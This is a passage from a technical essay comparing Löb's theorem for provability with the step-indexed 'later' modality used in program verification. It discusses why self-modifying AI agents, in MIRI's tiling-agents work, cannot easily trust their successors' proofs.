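On this view, it matters whether a modality concerns proofs or time, so Löb's theorem should also restrict programmers when they reason about code. The nLab page gives the example of a self-interpreter for a total language, one in which every program finishes. The self-interpreter would take the code of any program in the language and return the value that program computes, so it would have type □A → A for every type A. If the language obeys Löb's theorem, the interpreter for each type A yields a program of that type. But some types have no values, and no program that finishes can have such a type, so the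 self-interpreter cannot exist. Its type has the same form as the soundness schema, and it is impossible for the same reason that a consistent system cannot prove every instance of that schema. Löb induction does not help, because an interpreter works on code and "later" is not a modality about code.

On this view, the verifiers' success is therefore compatible with the agents' failure. The verifiers have shown that induction on step counts is a good way to reason about programs. Their success has no bearing on whether an agent can trust a successor's proofs.

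### A real obstacle that counting steps reduces

One can agree that Löb's theorem describes a real limit and still think that agents can learn something from the verifiers. Fallenstein argued that the limit is real in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. Löb's theorem is one of several results based on self-reference. Alfred Tarski showed that a powerful formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true, and Turing showed that no program can decide for all programs whether they run forever. Similar arguments apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning. Fallenstein therefore thought that replacing proofs with probabilities was unlikely to make the problem disappear.

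The hope for a partial repair comes from how verifiers handle programs that run forever, where each use of the assumption takes one step. An agent might treat trust the same way, replacing the soundness schema, "what is provable is true", with the delayed soundness schema, □φ → ▷φ, which means that what is provable holds with one step fewer remaining.

In the water-tank example, the goal would change from "the tank never overflows" to "the tank does not overflow in the next n days". An agent with ten days left would need to trust its successor's proofs about nine days, and that successor would need to trust the next one's proofs about eight. No agent would have to claim that its own theory is sound without qualification. Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" is a theory of this kind, in which each use of trust reduces by one a number that the theory leaves unspecified.

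The researchers who pursued such repairs made modest claims for them. The post announcing the tiling paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, presents the paper as part of a series on open problems. In the interview, Fallenstein did not expect the current results to apply directly to a future AI, and hoped only that they would lead to insights that could then produce a safe design.

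### Four questions that divide the views

**Does "later" permit self-trust?** The reconstructed argument depends on the premise that if verifiers can safely use a claim while proving it, an agent can safely use its own reliability in the same way. This requires "later" to support some version of "what I prove is true". Anyone who thinks the two rules are about different things will deny that it does, because ▷P is not a statement about proofs. Settling the question requires comparing the laws of □ and ▷ to see which of them Löb's theorem depends on.

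Verifiers trust Löb induction because someone has proved an adequacy theorem showing that the logic containing it is sound. An agent could copy this method if the logic could prove the theorem about itself, but if the proof needs a stronger theory, the agent needs one too. Similarly, Steinhardt's analyser, run on its own code, might confirm that the code never reads memory before allocating it, but an agent would want to know whether the analyser's verdicts are correct.

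A verifier can prove a claim for every n and conclude that it holds forever, but an agent with a particular number of steps left may not be able to. What step-counted trust gives an agent depends partly on how the agent gets its starting number, what happens when the number reaches zero, and whether each successor has to be weaker than its predecessor.

On one view, an agent does not need provable soundness, so the Löbian obstacle could be a real limit on formal theories and still matter little for AI. Steinhardt took this position in an October 2013 conversation with MIRI, which Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He disagreed that AI researchers generally regard reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem, and he objected to relying entirely on formal theorem-proving. Yudkowsky replied that he trusts a statistical guarantee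 for exactly what it states. He accepted that a thousand independent draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from that barrel. But he argued that a system that becomes superintelligent enters conditions that no earlier test covered, and that any change to its own code could permanently alter its goals.

Fallenstein quantified the worry in the MIRI interview. An AI would have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through billions of rewrites if each rewrite had a risk below one in 100 billion of changing them. Steinhardt had suggested using martingales, a tool from probability theory, to bound the total risk over a long period even when every step is uncertain. Fallenstein agreed that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still need extreme confidence. Experiments cannot provide that confidence, because nobody can simulate an AI that has spread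 through the solar system. Formally verified proof was the only method Fallenstein knew of that could. The proofs would cover how the program behaves on an ideal computer, and probabilistic reasoning would deal with hardware faults.

Another critic in the LessWrong thread replied that an agent could test its successor in simulation without proving anything about its soundness. Fallenstein eventually suggested to Steinhardt that they disagreed about whether some form of reasoning closer to human thought than to logic could escape Löb's theorem and still be safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely.

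## Which laws the two modalities share

"Later" could give an agent self-trust only if it supported some version of "what I prove is true". For provability, this is the soundness schema □φ → φ, and the counterpart for "later" is ▷P → P. The two modalities share several laws, including a form of Löb's theorem, but neither schema is a law of its modality, and "later" rules out its schema more strongly than provability does.

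### The laws side by side

In the table's provability column, A and B stand for any arithmetical sentences, and a law holds if Peano Arithmetic proves every instance of it. In the "later" column, ▷ replaces □, A and B stand for any propositions about step counts, and a law holds if every instance is true at every step count.

| Law | Provability in Peano Arithmetic | "Later" |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | yes | yes |
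| Necessitation: from A, infer □A | yes | yes |
| □A → □□A | yes | yes |
| Weak Löb axiom: □(□A → A) → □A | yes | yes |
| Completeness principle: A → □A | no | yes |
| Strong Löb axiom: (□A → A) → A | no | yes |
| □(A ∨ B) → (□A ∨ □B) | no | yes |
| Soundness: □A → A | no | no |

For provability, the first three rows are the derivability conditions. For "later", necessitation holds because a proposition that holds at every count also holds one count down. Distribution holds because if A → B and A both hold one count down, so does B. The weak Löb axiom is Löb's theorem stated inside the theory. Peano Arithmetic can carry out the derivation of the theorem, so it proves that if □A → A is provable, then A is provable.

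The completeness principle, A → □A, means that A is provable if it is true. Peano Arithmetic proves this principle for sentences of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". If such a number exists, the calculation confirming that it passes amounts to a proof. □A is such a sentence, since it means that some number codes a proof of A, and this is why □A → □□A holds. This reasoning does not extend to claims about all numbers, because no calculation can check every number. The consistency of Peano Arithmetic, for example, is the claim that no number codes a proof of a contradiction. If this claim is true, Peano Arithmetic does not prove it.

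The law for "or" fails for provability because Peano Arithmetic neither proves nor refutes some sentences. If A is one of them, the theory proves A ∨ ¬A by the law of excluded middle, but □A and □¬A are both false. The law holds for "later" because if A ∨ B holds one count down, then A holds there or B does.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the provability column is complete. Let GL be the modal logic whose axioms are the tautologies of ordinary logic, distribution, □A → □□A and the weak Löb axiom, and whose rules are necessitation and modus ponens. Solovay showed that GL proves a modal formula exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves every sentence you get by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences. Any law that GL does not prove therefore fails for some choice of sentences.

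*Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) notes that Solovay's proof works for Peano Arithmetic and also for much stronger theories, including Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, as long as they prove no false sentence of the form "some number passes this computable test". An agent that moves from arithmetic to set theory can prove many more theorems, but the general laws of its own provability stay the same, and they still don't include soundness.

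In 1933 Gödel used S4, a modal logic that does contain □A → A, to interpret intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle. Ardeshir and Mojtahedi (2018), in *The Σ₁-Provability Logic of HA*, explain why S4 cannot describe provability in Peano Arithmetic. ¬□⊥ is a theorem of S4, so Peano Arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency.

### Self-trust under "later"

Löb induction gives (▷P → P) → P. The converse, P → (▷P → P), holds in propositional logic, since a true claim follows from any assumption. So ▷P → P and P are equivalent, and asserting "if P holds with one fewer step remaining, then P holds" amounts to asserting P.

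The rule is still useful to the verifier of the loop. She proved ▷P → P by examining the instructions, and the equivalence explains why that was enough. She could not have assumed ▷P → P at the outset merely because it sounds reasonable. An agent that wants self-trust would like to make this kind of assumption for all claims at once.

The assumption ▷P → P is false when P is a contradiction, ⊥. The implication ▷⊥ → ⊥ fails at 0 steps, and therefore at every step count, since an implication holds at a count only if it also holds at every smaller one. Adding ▷P → P as an axiom for every P would make the logic inconsistent.

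If Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, every sentence of the form □φ → φ is true, though the theory proves such a sentence only when it also proves φ. Adding all these sentences as axioms then gives a stronger theory that still proves only truths. The corresponding schema for "later", ▷φ → φ, is not true in general, so it can't be added in the same way.

Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*, consider formulas built only from ⊥, the modality and the ordinary connectives. They show that in any logic with the strong Löb axiom and the basic laws of the modality, each of these formulas is equivalent to ⊥, to ⊥ with the modality applied one or more times, or to a formula that is always true. For "later", ▷⊥ means that no steps remain, ▷▷⊥ that at most one remains, and so on. So these formulas can put an upper limit on the number of remaining steps, but none of them means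 "at least one step remains". The obvious candidate, ¬▷⊥, is ▷⊥ → ⊥, which is false everywhere.

### Why a classical theory cannot adopt the missing law

Since "later" has the completeness principle and arithmetic lacks it, one might hope to strengthen arithmetic by adding it. Suppose that a theory T includes Peano Arithmetic and proves A → □A for every sentence A, where □ stands for provability in T itself. Let Con be the consistency statement ¬□⊥, which is the same as □⊥ → ⊥. Then T proves:

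1. Con → □Con (completeness principle)
2. □Con → □⊥ (weak Löb axiom, with ⊥ for A)
3. Con → □⊥ (from 1 and 2)
4. □⊥ (from 3)

The last step uses excluded middle. Either □⊥ or Con is true, and if Con is true, line 3 gives □⊥. So T proves that T is inconsistent.

T may still be consistent. Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent if Peano Arithmetic is, because Peano Arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. The new theory proves that its own axioms lead to a contradiction, and hence to every sentence. □A is therefore a theorem for every A, and each A → □A follows trivially. Visser and Litak describe the general result that, with the strong Löb axiom, a classical modal logic makes every boxed formula equivalent to a tautology. In such a theory, the agent with the water tank could prove that its successor has a safety proof for every valve setting,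 including the one that floods the tank, so it would learn nothing from proving this.

"Later" avoids this because step-counted logic is intuitionistic. At 1 step, ▷⊥ and ¬▷⊥ are both false, so excluded middle fails and the last line of the derivation no longer follows. Provability can also satisfy the completeness principle when the underlying logic is intuitionistic.

### An arithmetic in which truth implies provability

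Heyting Arithmetic (HA) is Peano Arithmetic without excluded middle. In HA, deriving a contradiction from ¬A proves ¬¬A, but this does not in general give A. In 1982 Albert Visser introduced HA*, which extends HA with A → □A for every sentence A, where □ stands for provability in HA* itself. HA* can be used to test the idea that provability would behave better if it obeyed the laws of "later".

The strong Löb axiom follows in HA* by a short argument, which Visser and Zoethout give for any provability predicate that satisfies the completeness principle:

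1. Assume □A → A.
2. The completeness principle, applied to this assumption, gives □(□A → A).
3. The weak Löb axiom gives □A.
4. The assumption gives A.

Conversely, the strong Löb axiom implies the completeness principle, A → □A. Suppose the strong axiom holds and A is true, and let B be "A and □A". Since B includes A, □B implies □A. A is already true, so □B → B. The strong axiom then gives B, which includes □A. The strong axiom is therefore equivalent to the weak axiom plus the completeness principle, so the fifth and sixth rows of the table record a single difference between the modalities.

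The provability predicate of HA* obeys (□A → A) → A, the rule that verifiers routinely use with ▷. Substituting ⊥ for A gives (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, which is the negation of Con, so HA* refutes its own consistency. By the argument that applied to ▷, HA* also makes □A → A equivalent to A for every A, so it cannot include the full soundness schema without becoming inconsistent. In the water-tank problem, the agent needed the step from "my successor has a proof that this setting is safe" to "this setting is safe". In HA*, that step is equivalent to the claim that the setting is safe.

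HA* is nevertheless consistent if HA is. Visser and Zoethout show that the two theories prove the same sentences of the form "some number passes this mechanical test". "There is a proof of a contradiction in HA*" is such a sentence, and HA does not prove it, so neither does HA*. HA* proves only that assuming its own consistency leads to a contradiction. A classical theory would conclude from this that a proof of a contradiction exists, but HA* cannot, because it lacks excluded middle.

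A theory that is consistent and refutes its own consistency sounds paradoxical. The way Visser constructed HA* makes it less so. He translated each arithmetical sentence into another one and let HA* consist of all sentences whose translations HA proves. Equations stay as they are, and the translation passes through "and", "or" and "there exists" without change. It adds something to the other two cases:

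- "If A then B" becomes "if A then B, and HA proves this".
- "For all x, A" becomes "for all x, A, and HA proves this".

A and B are themselves translated first. Every translated sentence implies its own provability, so HA* satisfies the completeness principle. The principle holds because the translation gives "if" and "for all" stronger meanings, without adding any new facts about proofs. Con is the implication □⊥ → ⊥, so its translation is "HA is consistent, and HA proves that HA is consistent". This is false by Gödel's second theorem, and HA can prove that it is false. HA*'s refutation of Con is therefore a correct theorem of HA, restated in words that mean something stronger than usual. Visser and Litak call HA* "perhaps, not philosophically a convincing theory", though logicians have used it to prove several results about HA.

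Mojtaba Mojtahedi pointed out to Visser that HA* also has laws of provability that do not follow from the strong Löb axiom. Visser and Zoethout therefore constructed another extension of HA, using a restricted notion of provability that admits only axioms with suitably small codes. For this theory, the laws of provability are exactly those that follow, over intuitionistic logic, from distribution, necessitation and the strong Löb axiom.

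The resemblance to "later" can go further still. If one applies the same translation to Peano Arithmetic, the result is a theory called PA*, which also lacks excluded middle. Ardeshir and Mojtahedi report Visser's theorem that its provability logic consists of distribution, necessitation, the weak Löb axiom, the completeness principle and one additional law:

□(A → B) → (A ∨ (A → B)).

This is also a law of "later". If A → B holds at every lower count, then at the present count either A holds, or A fails and so A → B holds. Together these laws make up the logic KM. Clouston and Goré showed that the propositional logic of ▷ is KM plus the principle that of any two propositions, one implies the other. That principle holds because step counts are linearly ordered, so of any two downward-closed sets of counts, one contains the other. Apart from this principle and its consequences, such as the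 law for "or" in the table, provability in PA* has the same laws as "later".

A list of laws cannot establish what a modality is about. People who say that the two rules have different subjects often cite the completeness principle, which holds for ▷ and fails for □, but provability in PA* also satisfies it and is still about proofs. Better laws do not by themselves remove the Löbian obstacle either, since provability in PA* has practically all the laws that verifiers rely on, and PA* still refutes its own consistency.

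### Worlds, steps and nonstandard proofs

Step counts end at 0, where ▷P is automatically true, so a verifier can start there and work upwards. Chains of worlds in the standard models of provability logic also end, so having an endpoint does not explain how the two modalities differ.

A Kripke model is a collection of worlds with a relation that determines which worlds are visible from which. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world visible from it. GL describes models in which, if v is visible from w and u is visible from v, then u is visible from w, and in which there is no infinite path where each world is visible from the one before.

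The weak Löb axiom holds in these models for the same reason that Löb induction holds for step counts. Suppose □A is false at w. Then A is false at some world visible from w. If A is also false at a world visible from that one, we can move there and repeat the step. Since no path is infinite, this ends at a world where A is false but true at everything visible from it. At that world □A is true and A is false, so □A → A is false. The world is visible from w, so □(□A → A) is false at w. Clouston and Goré used the same argument from the last refuter for "later".

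The absence of infinite paths also rules out □A → A as a law for either modality. That law would require every world to be accessible from itself, and repeating that step forever would give an infinite path. In both kinds of model, □A therefore depends only on whether A holds at other worlds or lower counts.

Both modalities can even use the same worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each world sees all the smaller ones. World 0 sees nothing, so □⊥ is true there, just as ▷⊥ is true at 0 steps. Negating these formulas gives different results for the two modalities.

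| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥, and also ▷⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ in provability logic | false | true | true | true |
| ¬▷⊥ in step-counted logic | false | false | false | false |

In provability logic, a negation is true wherever the formula it negates is false, so ¬□⊥ is false at world 0 and true from world 1 upwards. It therefore cannot be a step-counted proposition, because those stay true as the count goes down. The completeness principle fails at world 1, where ¬□⊥ is true but □¬□⊥ is false. Step-counted logic avoids this by requiring an implication to hold at all lower counts as well. Since ▷⊥ is true at 0, ¬▷⊥ is false at every count.

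The worlds also stand for different things. A step count measures how much of a program's run is left to consider, while a world in a model of GL is better understood as a way things might be, as far as the theory can prove. Solovay's proof depends on this connection. He took a model in which a modal formula fails and imitated its worlds with arithmetical sentences, which yields an instance of the formula that Peano Arithmetic does not prove. The theory cannot exclude world 0, though it looks impossible on this reading, because □⊥ claims only that a contradiction is provable.

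□φ means that some number p codes a proof of φ in T. For the ordinary natural numbers, this is true exactly when T proves φ. But the axioms of T are also true in other structures. If T is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove ¬□⊥, so □⊥ can be added to T as an axiom without contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms are true. So some structure satisfies every axiom of T and contains an object p for which "p codes a proof of ⊥" is true.

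That object is a nonstandard number, larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. It cannot be an ordinary number, because T proves by calculation, for each of those, that it does not code a proof of ⊥. The nonstandard number still obeys every law of addition, multiplication and induction that T contains. The "proof" it codes satisfies T's definition of a proof but has no finite length, so nobody could write it out and no computer could finish checking it.

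A theorem of T must be true in every structure that satisfies T's axioms, including this one. Here □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false and T cannot prove it. T can prove each of the cases p = 0, p = 1, p = 2 and so on but not the general statement, because the general statement also covers the nonstandard numbers that T's axioms allow.

A real successor finds only finite proofs, so people who reason about it from outside can disregard nonstandard ones. The agent cannot, because it would have to express this restriction in T, and no sentence or set of axioms in T's language admits all the ordinary numbers and excludes everything else. Any theory in the same kind of language that is true of the natural numbers also has nonstandard models.

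At 0 steps, ▷⊥ is true because no steps remain to check, and the formula does not claim that any object exists. The verifier loses nothing here, since she asked about a stretch of the program's run and has reached its end. The agent is worse off, because in a structure with a nonstandard proof, "there is a proof that this valve setting is safe" can be true while the setting floods the tank.

### One theorem for both modalities

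Sridhar Ramesh explains why Löb's theorem appears in both subjects by describing their common pattern in terms of categories, which consist of objects and arrows between them. Ikeda reorganised this account in a master's thesis. For a formal theory, the objects are roughly its formulas, and an arrow from A to B is a proof of B from A. For a programming language, the objects are types and the arrows are programs.

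A geminal category contains a version of such a category within itself, just as arithmetic contains coded versions of its own formulas and proofs. One operation takes each formula to its code, and a second takes a code to the object that represents its coded proofs. Ikeda identifies the first with Gödel coding and the second with the provability predicate. Applying the first and then the second gives □. Further conditions ensure that the inner category can also code itself.

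Löb's theorem is not part of the definition. Ikeda derives it by using a general fixed point theorem twice:

1. For any object A, the first use produces an object B that matches the coded proofs of A from B. In the notation of logic, B is equivalent to □(B → A). The self-referential sentence L in the usual proof of Löb's theorem supplies such an object, namely □L.
2. With B available, the second use turns any arrow from □A to A into a proof of A.

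The same argument, carried out in the inner category, gives a counterpart of the weak Löb axiom for every geminal category. Ikeda presents this as a new result. A counterpart of □A → □□A also holds. The framework covers classical theories, the Kripke models of GL and the topos of trees, where "later" is interpreted. It is recent, and Ikeda says it is not yet widely recognized.

The completeness principle and the strong Löb axiom cannot follow from the definition of a geminal category, because both fail in sound classical theories, which are among the examples. Soundness cannot follow either. The laws that the unified theory proves for all cases are, in effect, those with a "yes" in both columns of the table. A verifier needs the strong Löb axiom to assume ▷P while proving P, and she has to derive that axiom from properties specific to step counts.

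The unification also weakens the view that the obstacle is an artifact of encoding trust as a statement about code numbers. Ikeda started from a similar concern. The usual proofs of Gödel's second theorem depend on details of the coding, and Ikeda wanted to isolate what is essential. Removing those details left a system that contains a version of itself, and Löb's theorem still followed. A defender could answer that an abstract form of coding is still coding. But an agent that reasons about a successor with the same theory needs some internal representation of that theory, and the result suggests that changing how the representation works will not remove the obstacle.

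Shared structure can also connect largely unrelated subjects. Visser and Litak describe a second framework, the guarded fixpoint categories of Stefan Milius and Tadeusz Litak, which builds in the strong Löb axiom instead of deriving a weaker one. The topos of trees is an example, and so are certain metric spaces, which are collections of points with distances between them. There □ shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, say one half. An arrow from □X to X is a function on X that at least halves the distance between any two points, and Banach's fixed point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. This is the strong Löb axiom for metric spaces, where it has no bearing on programs or proofs.

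In this example, the axiom holds for spaces but fails for their properties. A property can be treated as the part of the space whose points have it. Shrinking the distances doesn't change which points are in that part, so the modality that □ induces on properties leaves every property M unchanged. The Löb rule lets one conclude that M holds of every point if □M implies M. Since □M is the same as M here, the rule would show that every property holds of every point. Visser and Litak cite a theorem of Birkedal and colleagues that rules out this failure in a class of categories that includes the topos of trees, where verifiers can use the rule for both data and propositions.

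## Where a program logic gets its soundness

The adequacy theorem that lets verifiers rely on Löb induction has to come from outside the logic. For Iris, it comes from the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The standard reference, *Iris from the ground up*, describes the logic as implemented in Rocq.

### From a guarded proof to a real run

In this setting a program is an expression that a machine simplifies one step at a time. A finished result, such as a number, is called a value. An expression that is not a value and cannot take a step is stuck, which corresponds to a crash.

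Crawford (2026), in *Adequacy with Later Credits in the Iris Logic*, a student project at Aarhus University, starts with a small language without memory. For an expression e and a property φ of results, the specification wp e {φ} (the "weakest precondition") holds if one of these is true:

- e is a value and φ is true of it.
- e can take a step, and ▷wp e′ {φ} holds for every e′ that e can step to.

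The definition refers to itself, but only behind a ▷. The adequacy theorem for this language is:

If Iris proves wp e {φ}, then every expression that e reaches in finitely many steps either is a value satisfying φ or can take another step.

The conclusion is an ordinary statement about runs and contains no ▷. To see how the proof works, suppose e steps to e′, which steps to e″.

1. Iris proves wp e {φ}.
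2. Since e takes a step, it is not a value, so the definition gives ▷wp e′ {φ}.
3. The same reasoning behind the ▷ gives ▷▷wp e″ {φ}.
4. Let C be the claim that e″ is not stuck and that φ is true of it if it is a value. By the definition, wp e″ {φ} implies C, so Iris proves ▷▷C.
5. A theorem of Iris holds at every step count, so ▷▷C holds at 2. This means that C holds at 0. But C is a plain fact about e″ that does not depend on the count, so C is true.

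At counts 0 and 1, ▷▷C is automatically true, so it gives no information about e″. A run of n steps produces n copies of ▷, so the result is informative only at count n or higher. If the proof in Iris were valid only up to count 1,000, it would cover only runs of up to 1,000 steps.

The last line therefore depends on quantifying over all counts in Rocq. In Crawford's account, "Iris proves P" means that P holds at every count (and, in the full logic, for all valid resources, such as memory). Iris has no code numbers for its own proofs here, and the theorem does not require Iris to prove that those proofs are sound.

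The theorem for the full logic also covers memory and programs that start several threads. Debian's copy of the Rocq proof, *adequacy.v*, contains a simple version for a program that starts with one thread. Given a suitable Iris proof, no thread is stuck after any finite run, and if the main thread has finished, its result has the property φ. φ has to be an ordinary Rocq proposition. A comment in the file places the conclusion "at the meta-level", which means in Rocq rather than in Iris.

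In an Iris proof, a verifier often has ▷P and wants P. Debian's *program-logic.tex*, part of the Iris documentation, lists four options. Some propositions, such as a statement of what a memory cell contains, are "timeless", and she can usually drop the ▷ from these. She can also postpone the problem by moving the ▷ inward, for example past a "there exists". Third, every program step removes at least one ▷. The newest option is a "later credit", a token that she receives when the program takes a step and can save to remove a ▷ elsewhere in the proof.

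Later credits, a convenient method of removing ▷ inside Iris, broke the existing proof of adequacy, which relied on a rule that no longer held for the new way of updating resources. The Rocq proof now goes through the verifier's argument twice, once to show that no thread is stuck and once to obtain the results. Crawford found a proof without this repetition for programs with a single thread. Both repairs took place in Rocq, so later credits needed a justification from outside Iris.

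### Theorems and assumptions

The adequacy proof uses the rule that if Iris proves ▷P, then Iris proves P. Crawford argues that if ▷P holds at every count, then for any n it holds at n + 1, which means exactly that P holds at n.

The implication ▷P → P fails when P is a contradiction, since ▷P at n would have to imply P at the same n. The rule that infers P from ▷P can use ▷P at n + 1 to establish P at n, because its premise holds at all counts.

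Dreyer and colleagues describe a similar difference for pairs of functions. In the step-indexed model they discuss, two functions count as equivalent only if, for every n, arguments equivalent for n steps give results equivalent for n steps. This is stronger than requiring that arguments equivalent for every n give results equivalent for every n. In both cases, an implication that holds at each step count also holds between the corresponding statements about all step counts, but the converse can fail.

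The rule lets a verifier drop the ▷ from ▷P only when ▷P is a theorem, so she cannot use it on the ▷P she assumes for Löb induction.

The parallel rule for provability is that if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ φ. It holds when T proves only truths, because □φ is then true, which means that T has a proof of φ. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, call this rule Kreisel's condition. Consistency alone does not guarantee it. Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that it has a proof of ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥ if Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The rule requires that T prove no false sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical test".

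The rule does not help agent A with the water tank. A wants to know what follows if its successor B finds a proof that a valve setting is safe, so □(bₖ → G) is an assumption in A's argument. The rule would apply only if T proved □(bₖ → G) outright. But then T would also prove bₖ → G, and A could have found the setting safe without relying on B.

T cannot even prove in general that it obeys the rule. For a sentence φ, that claim is

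□□φ → □φ,

which is the soundness schema with □φ in place of φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T also proves □φ. If T is sound, it proves the claim only for sentences that are already theorems.

### Clock quantifiers

For "later", by contrast, one can state the rule as an implication and prove it inside the theory, provided that the theory can quantify over all step counts. Some guarded type theories do this with clocks. In these theories, ▷ has a label κ, and a value of type ▷κA becomes available after one tick of the clock κ. Robert Atkey and Conor McBride introduced the idea in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion* (2013). A value of type ∀κ.A is a value of A that works for any clock, however many ticks the clock has left. The theories then provide a function

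∀κ.▷κA → ∀κ.A.

The function removes a "later" only from something constructed without assumptions about the clock κ. During Löb induction, a verifier has assumed ▷κP for one κ, so she cannot use the function to obtain P.

The stream zeros is defined as a 0 followed by zeros itself. Its second element is behind one "later", its third behind two, and so on. Since the definition works for every clock κ, a programmer can quantify over κ and remove the "laters" one at a time. This gives the thousandth element as a value of type ∀κ.Nat, where Nat is the type of natural numbers. A number does not depend on a clock, so a further rule turns this into an ordinary value of type Nat. Types that allow this step are called clock-irrelevant.

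The justification comes from a model outside the type theory. In simplified form, a value of ∀κ.A is an endless sequence of better and better approximations, one for each step count. A value of ∀κ.▷κA is a sequence that starts with a dummy element and continues with approximations to a value of A. Dropping the dummy and renumbering the rest gives a value of ∀κ.A. The result still has an entry for every step count because the original sequence is endless, whereas a finite sequence would end up one entry short.

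Gratzer uses an "always" modality for the same purpose. In Gatsby, "always later A" is the same as "always A", so a programmer can take the nth Fibonacci number out from behind n "laters". Gratzer grants that clocks are more flexible in some respects and that nested guarded types require them. But clocks need a more complicated model, and the restriction to clock-irrelevant types makes it harder to have a well-behaved universe (a type whose elements are types).

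"Always" also shows which part of Löb's theorem does the damage. For propositions in the step-count model, "always P" holds at every count if P does, and at no count otherwise. Both of these implications are therefore valid for every P:

- always ▷P → always P
- always P → P

The first is the rule from the adequacy proof, now written as an implication. The second has the form of the soundness schema. "Always" also satisfies the derivability conditions D1 to D3, which are among the hypotheses of Löb's theorem. If the theorem applied here, every proposition would be provable.

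The proof of Löb's theorem does not apply to "always", because to reach a contradiction it would need a proposition L equivalent to "always L → ⊥", and no such L exists. If L holds at every count, then so does "always L", so "always L → ⊥" is false everywhere, and therefore so is L. If L fails at some count, then "always L" holds nowhere, so "always L → ⊥" is true everywhere, and therefore so is L. Both cases are contradictory. For provability, the corresponding sentence does exist, because Gödel's coding supplies a self-referential sentence for any property that T can express.

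An agent therefore cannot replace provability with "always". It knows that its successor has a proof of φ, which is □φ. If it could get from □φ to "always φ", the second implication would give it φ, and it would have the soundness schema for □ after all.

### What a checker can verify about itself

Steinhardt argued on LessWrong that nothing special happens when a program analyser takes its own code as input. This is right if the analyser is checking the code against a specification. For example, a program might read a list of sentences and accept the list if it is a proof in T. One can prove, even in T, that the program accepts the list with code p as a proof of φ exactly when Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝) is true. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the claim is only about which lists the program accepts.

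A needs such a result to be sure that B acts only on valid proofs. To get from "a proof exists that this setting is safe" to "this setting is safe", A must also trust T. If T had a false axiom, even a correct checker would accept proofs of false sentences.

Proof assistants that verify themselves have to deal with both questions. Rocq (formerly Coq) accepts a proof only if its kernel, a relatively small part of the program, confirms that the proof has the right type. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a new type checker for most of the kernel's language, leaving out the module system and one other feature, and proved in Coq that the checker follows the language's formal rules.

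The proof by Sozeau and colleagues assumes strong normalisation, which means that every well-typed program in the language finishes, whatever the order of its steps. The checker compares types by running the programs they contain, so without this assumption it might run forever. But strong normalisation also implies that Coq is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would be a program that returns an element of an empty type, and such a program cannot finish because there is no element to return. So by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Coq cannot prove strong normalisation for its whole language if it is consistent. Sozeau and colleagues also assumed some properties of the guard condition, the test that decides which recursive definitions Coq accepts. They later proved, still assuming normalisation, that the checker accepts everything the rules allow.

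Researchers have gone further with HOL, a higher-order logic that several proof assistants use, and have proved the logic itself sound. John Harrison, in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), gave two versions of the argument for the logic without its rules for definitions:

- HOL proves the consistency of HOL without the axiom of infinity, which states that an infinite collection exists.
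- HOL with an extra axiom, which supplies a much larger universe of sets, proves the consistency of HOL with the axiom of infinity.

Ramana Kumar and colleagues extended this in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016). Working in the proof assistant HOL4, they included the rules for definitions and verified an implementation of the kernel. Their soundness theorem assumes, as a hypothesis rather than a new axiom, that there is a universe satisfying the usual laws of set theory. For full HOL, this universe must contain an infinite set. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove that a universe with an infinite set exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

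Fallenstein and Kumar brought this work to the problem of self-modifying agents in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, assuming that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite size so great that HOL cannot prove there is one, and the sets below it are enough to build a model of HOL. The argument has three steps:

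1. HOL is sound, so if φ is provable in HOL, φ is true in the model.
2. For the particular φ in question, their tool produces a proof that φ means the same inside the model as outside it.
3. Therefore φ is true.

This is a soundness schema that a computer can use. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem because "provable" refers to HOL without the large cardinal, while the proof of the schema uses the large cardinal. An agent that adopts the large cardinal as an axiom can trust a successor that reasons in plain HOL, but it still lacks a proof that its own enlarged theory is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar also assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to implement "model polymorphism", a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

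Self-verification is useful even with these assumptions. The most common faults in a proof checker are programming errors, and a proof that the code follows the rules rules out those within its scope. Users of the checker then have to trust a mathematical assumption, such as strong normalisation, instead of thousands of lines of code. An agent may trust such an assumption too, but it cannot derive it from the theory it is trying to justify.

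### Machine-checked proofs of Löb's theorem

Proof assistants can reason about formal theories, so they can check a proof of Löb's theorem. In their TYPES conference talk *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) asked whether assuming a form of Church's thesis would avoid the laborious parts of the usual proof. The version they assumed implies that for every function f on the natural numbers, some arithmetical formula describes f, and Peano Arithmetic proves the value of f at each particular number.

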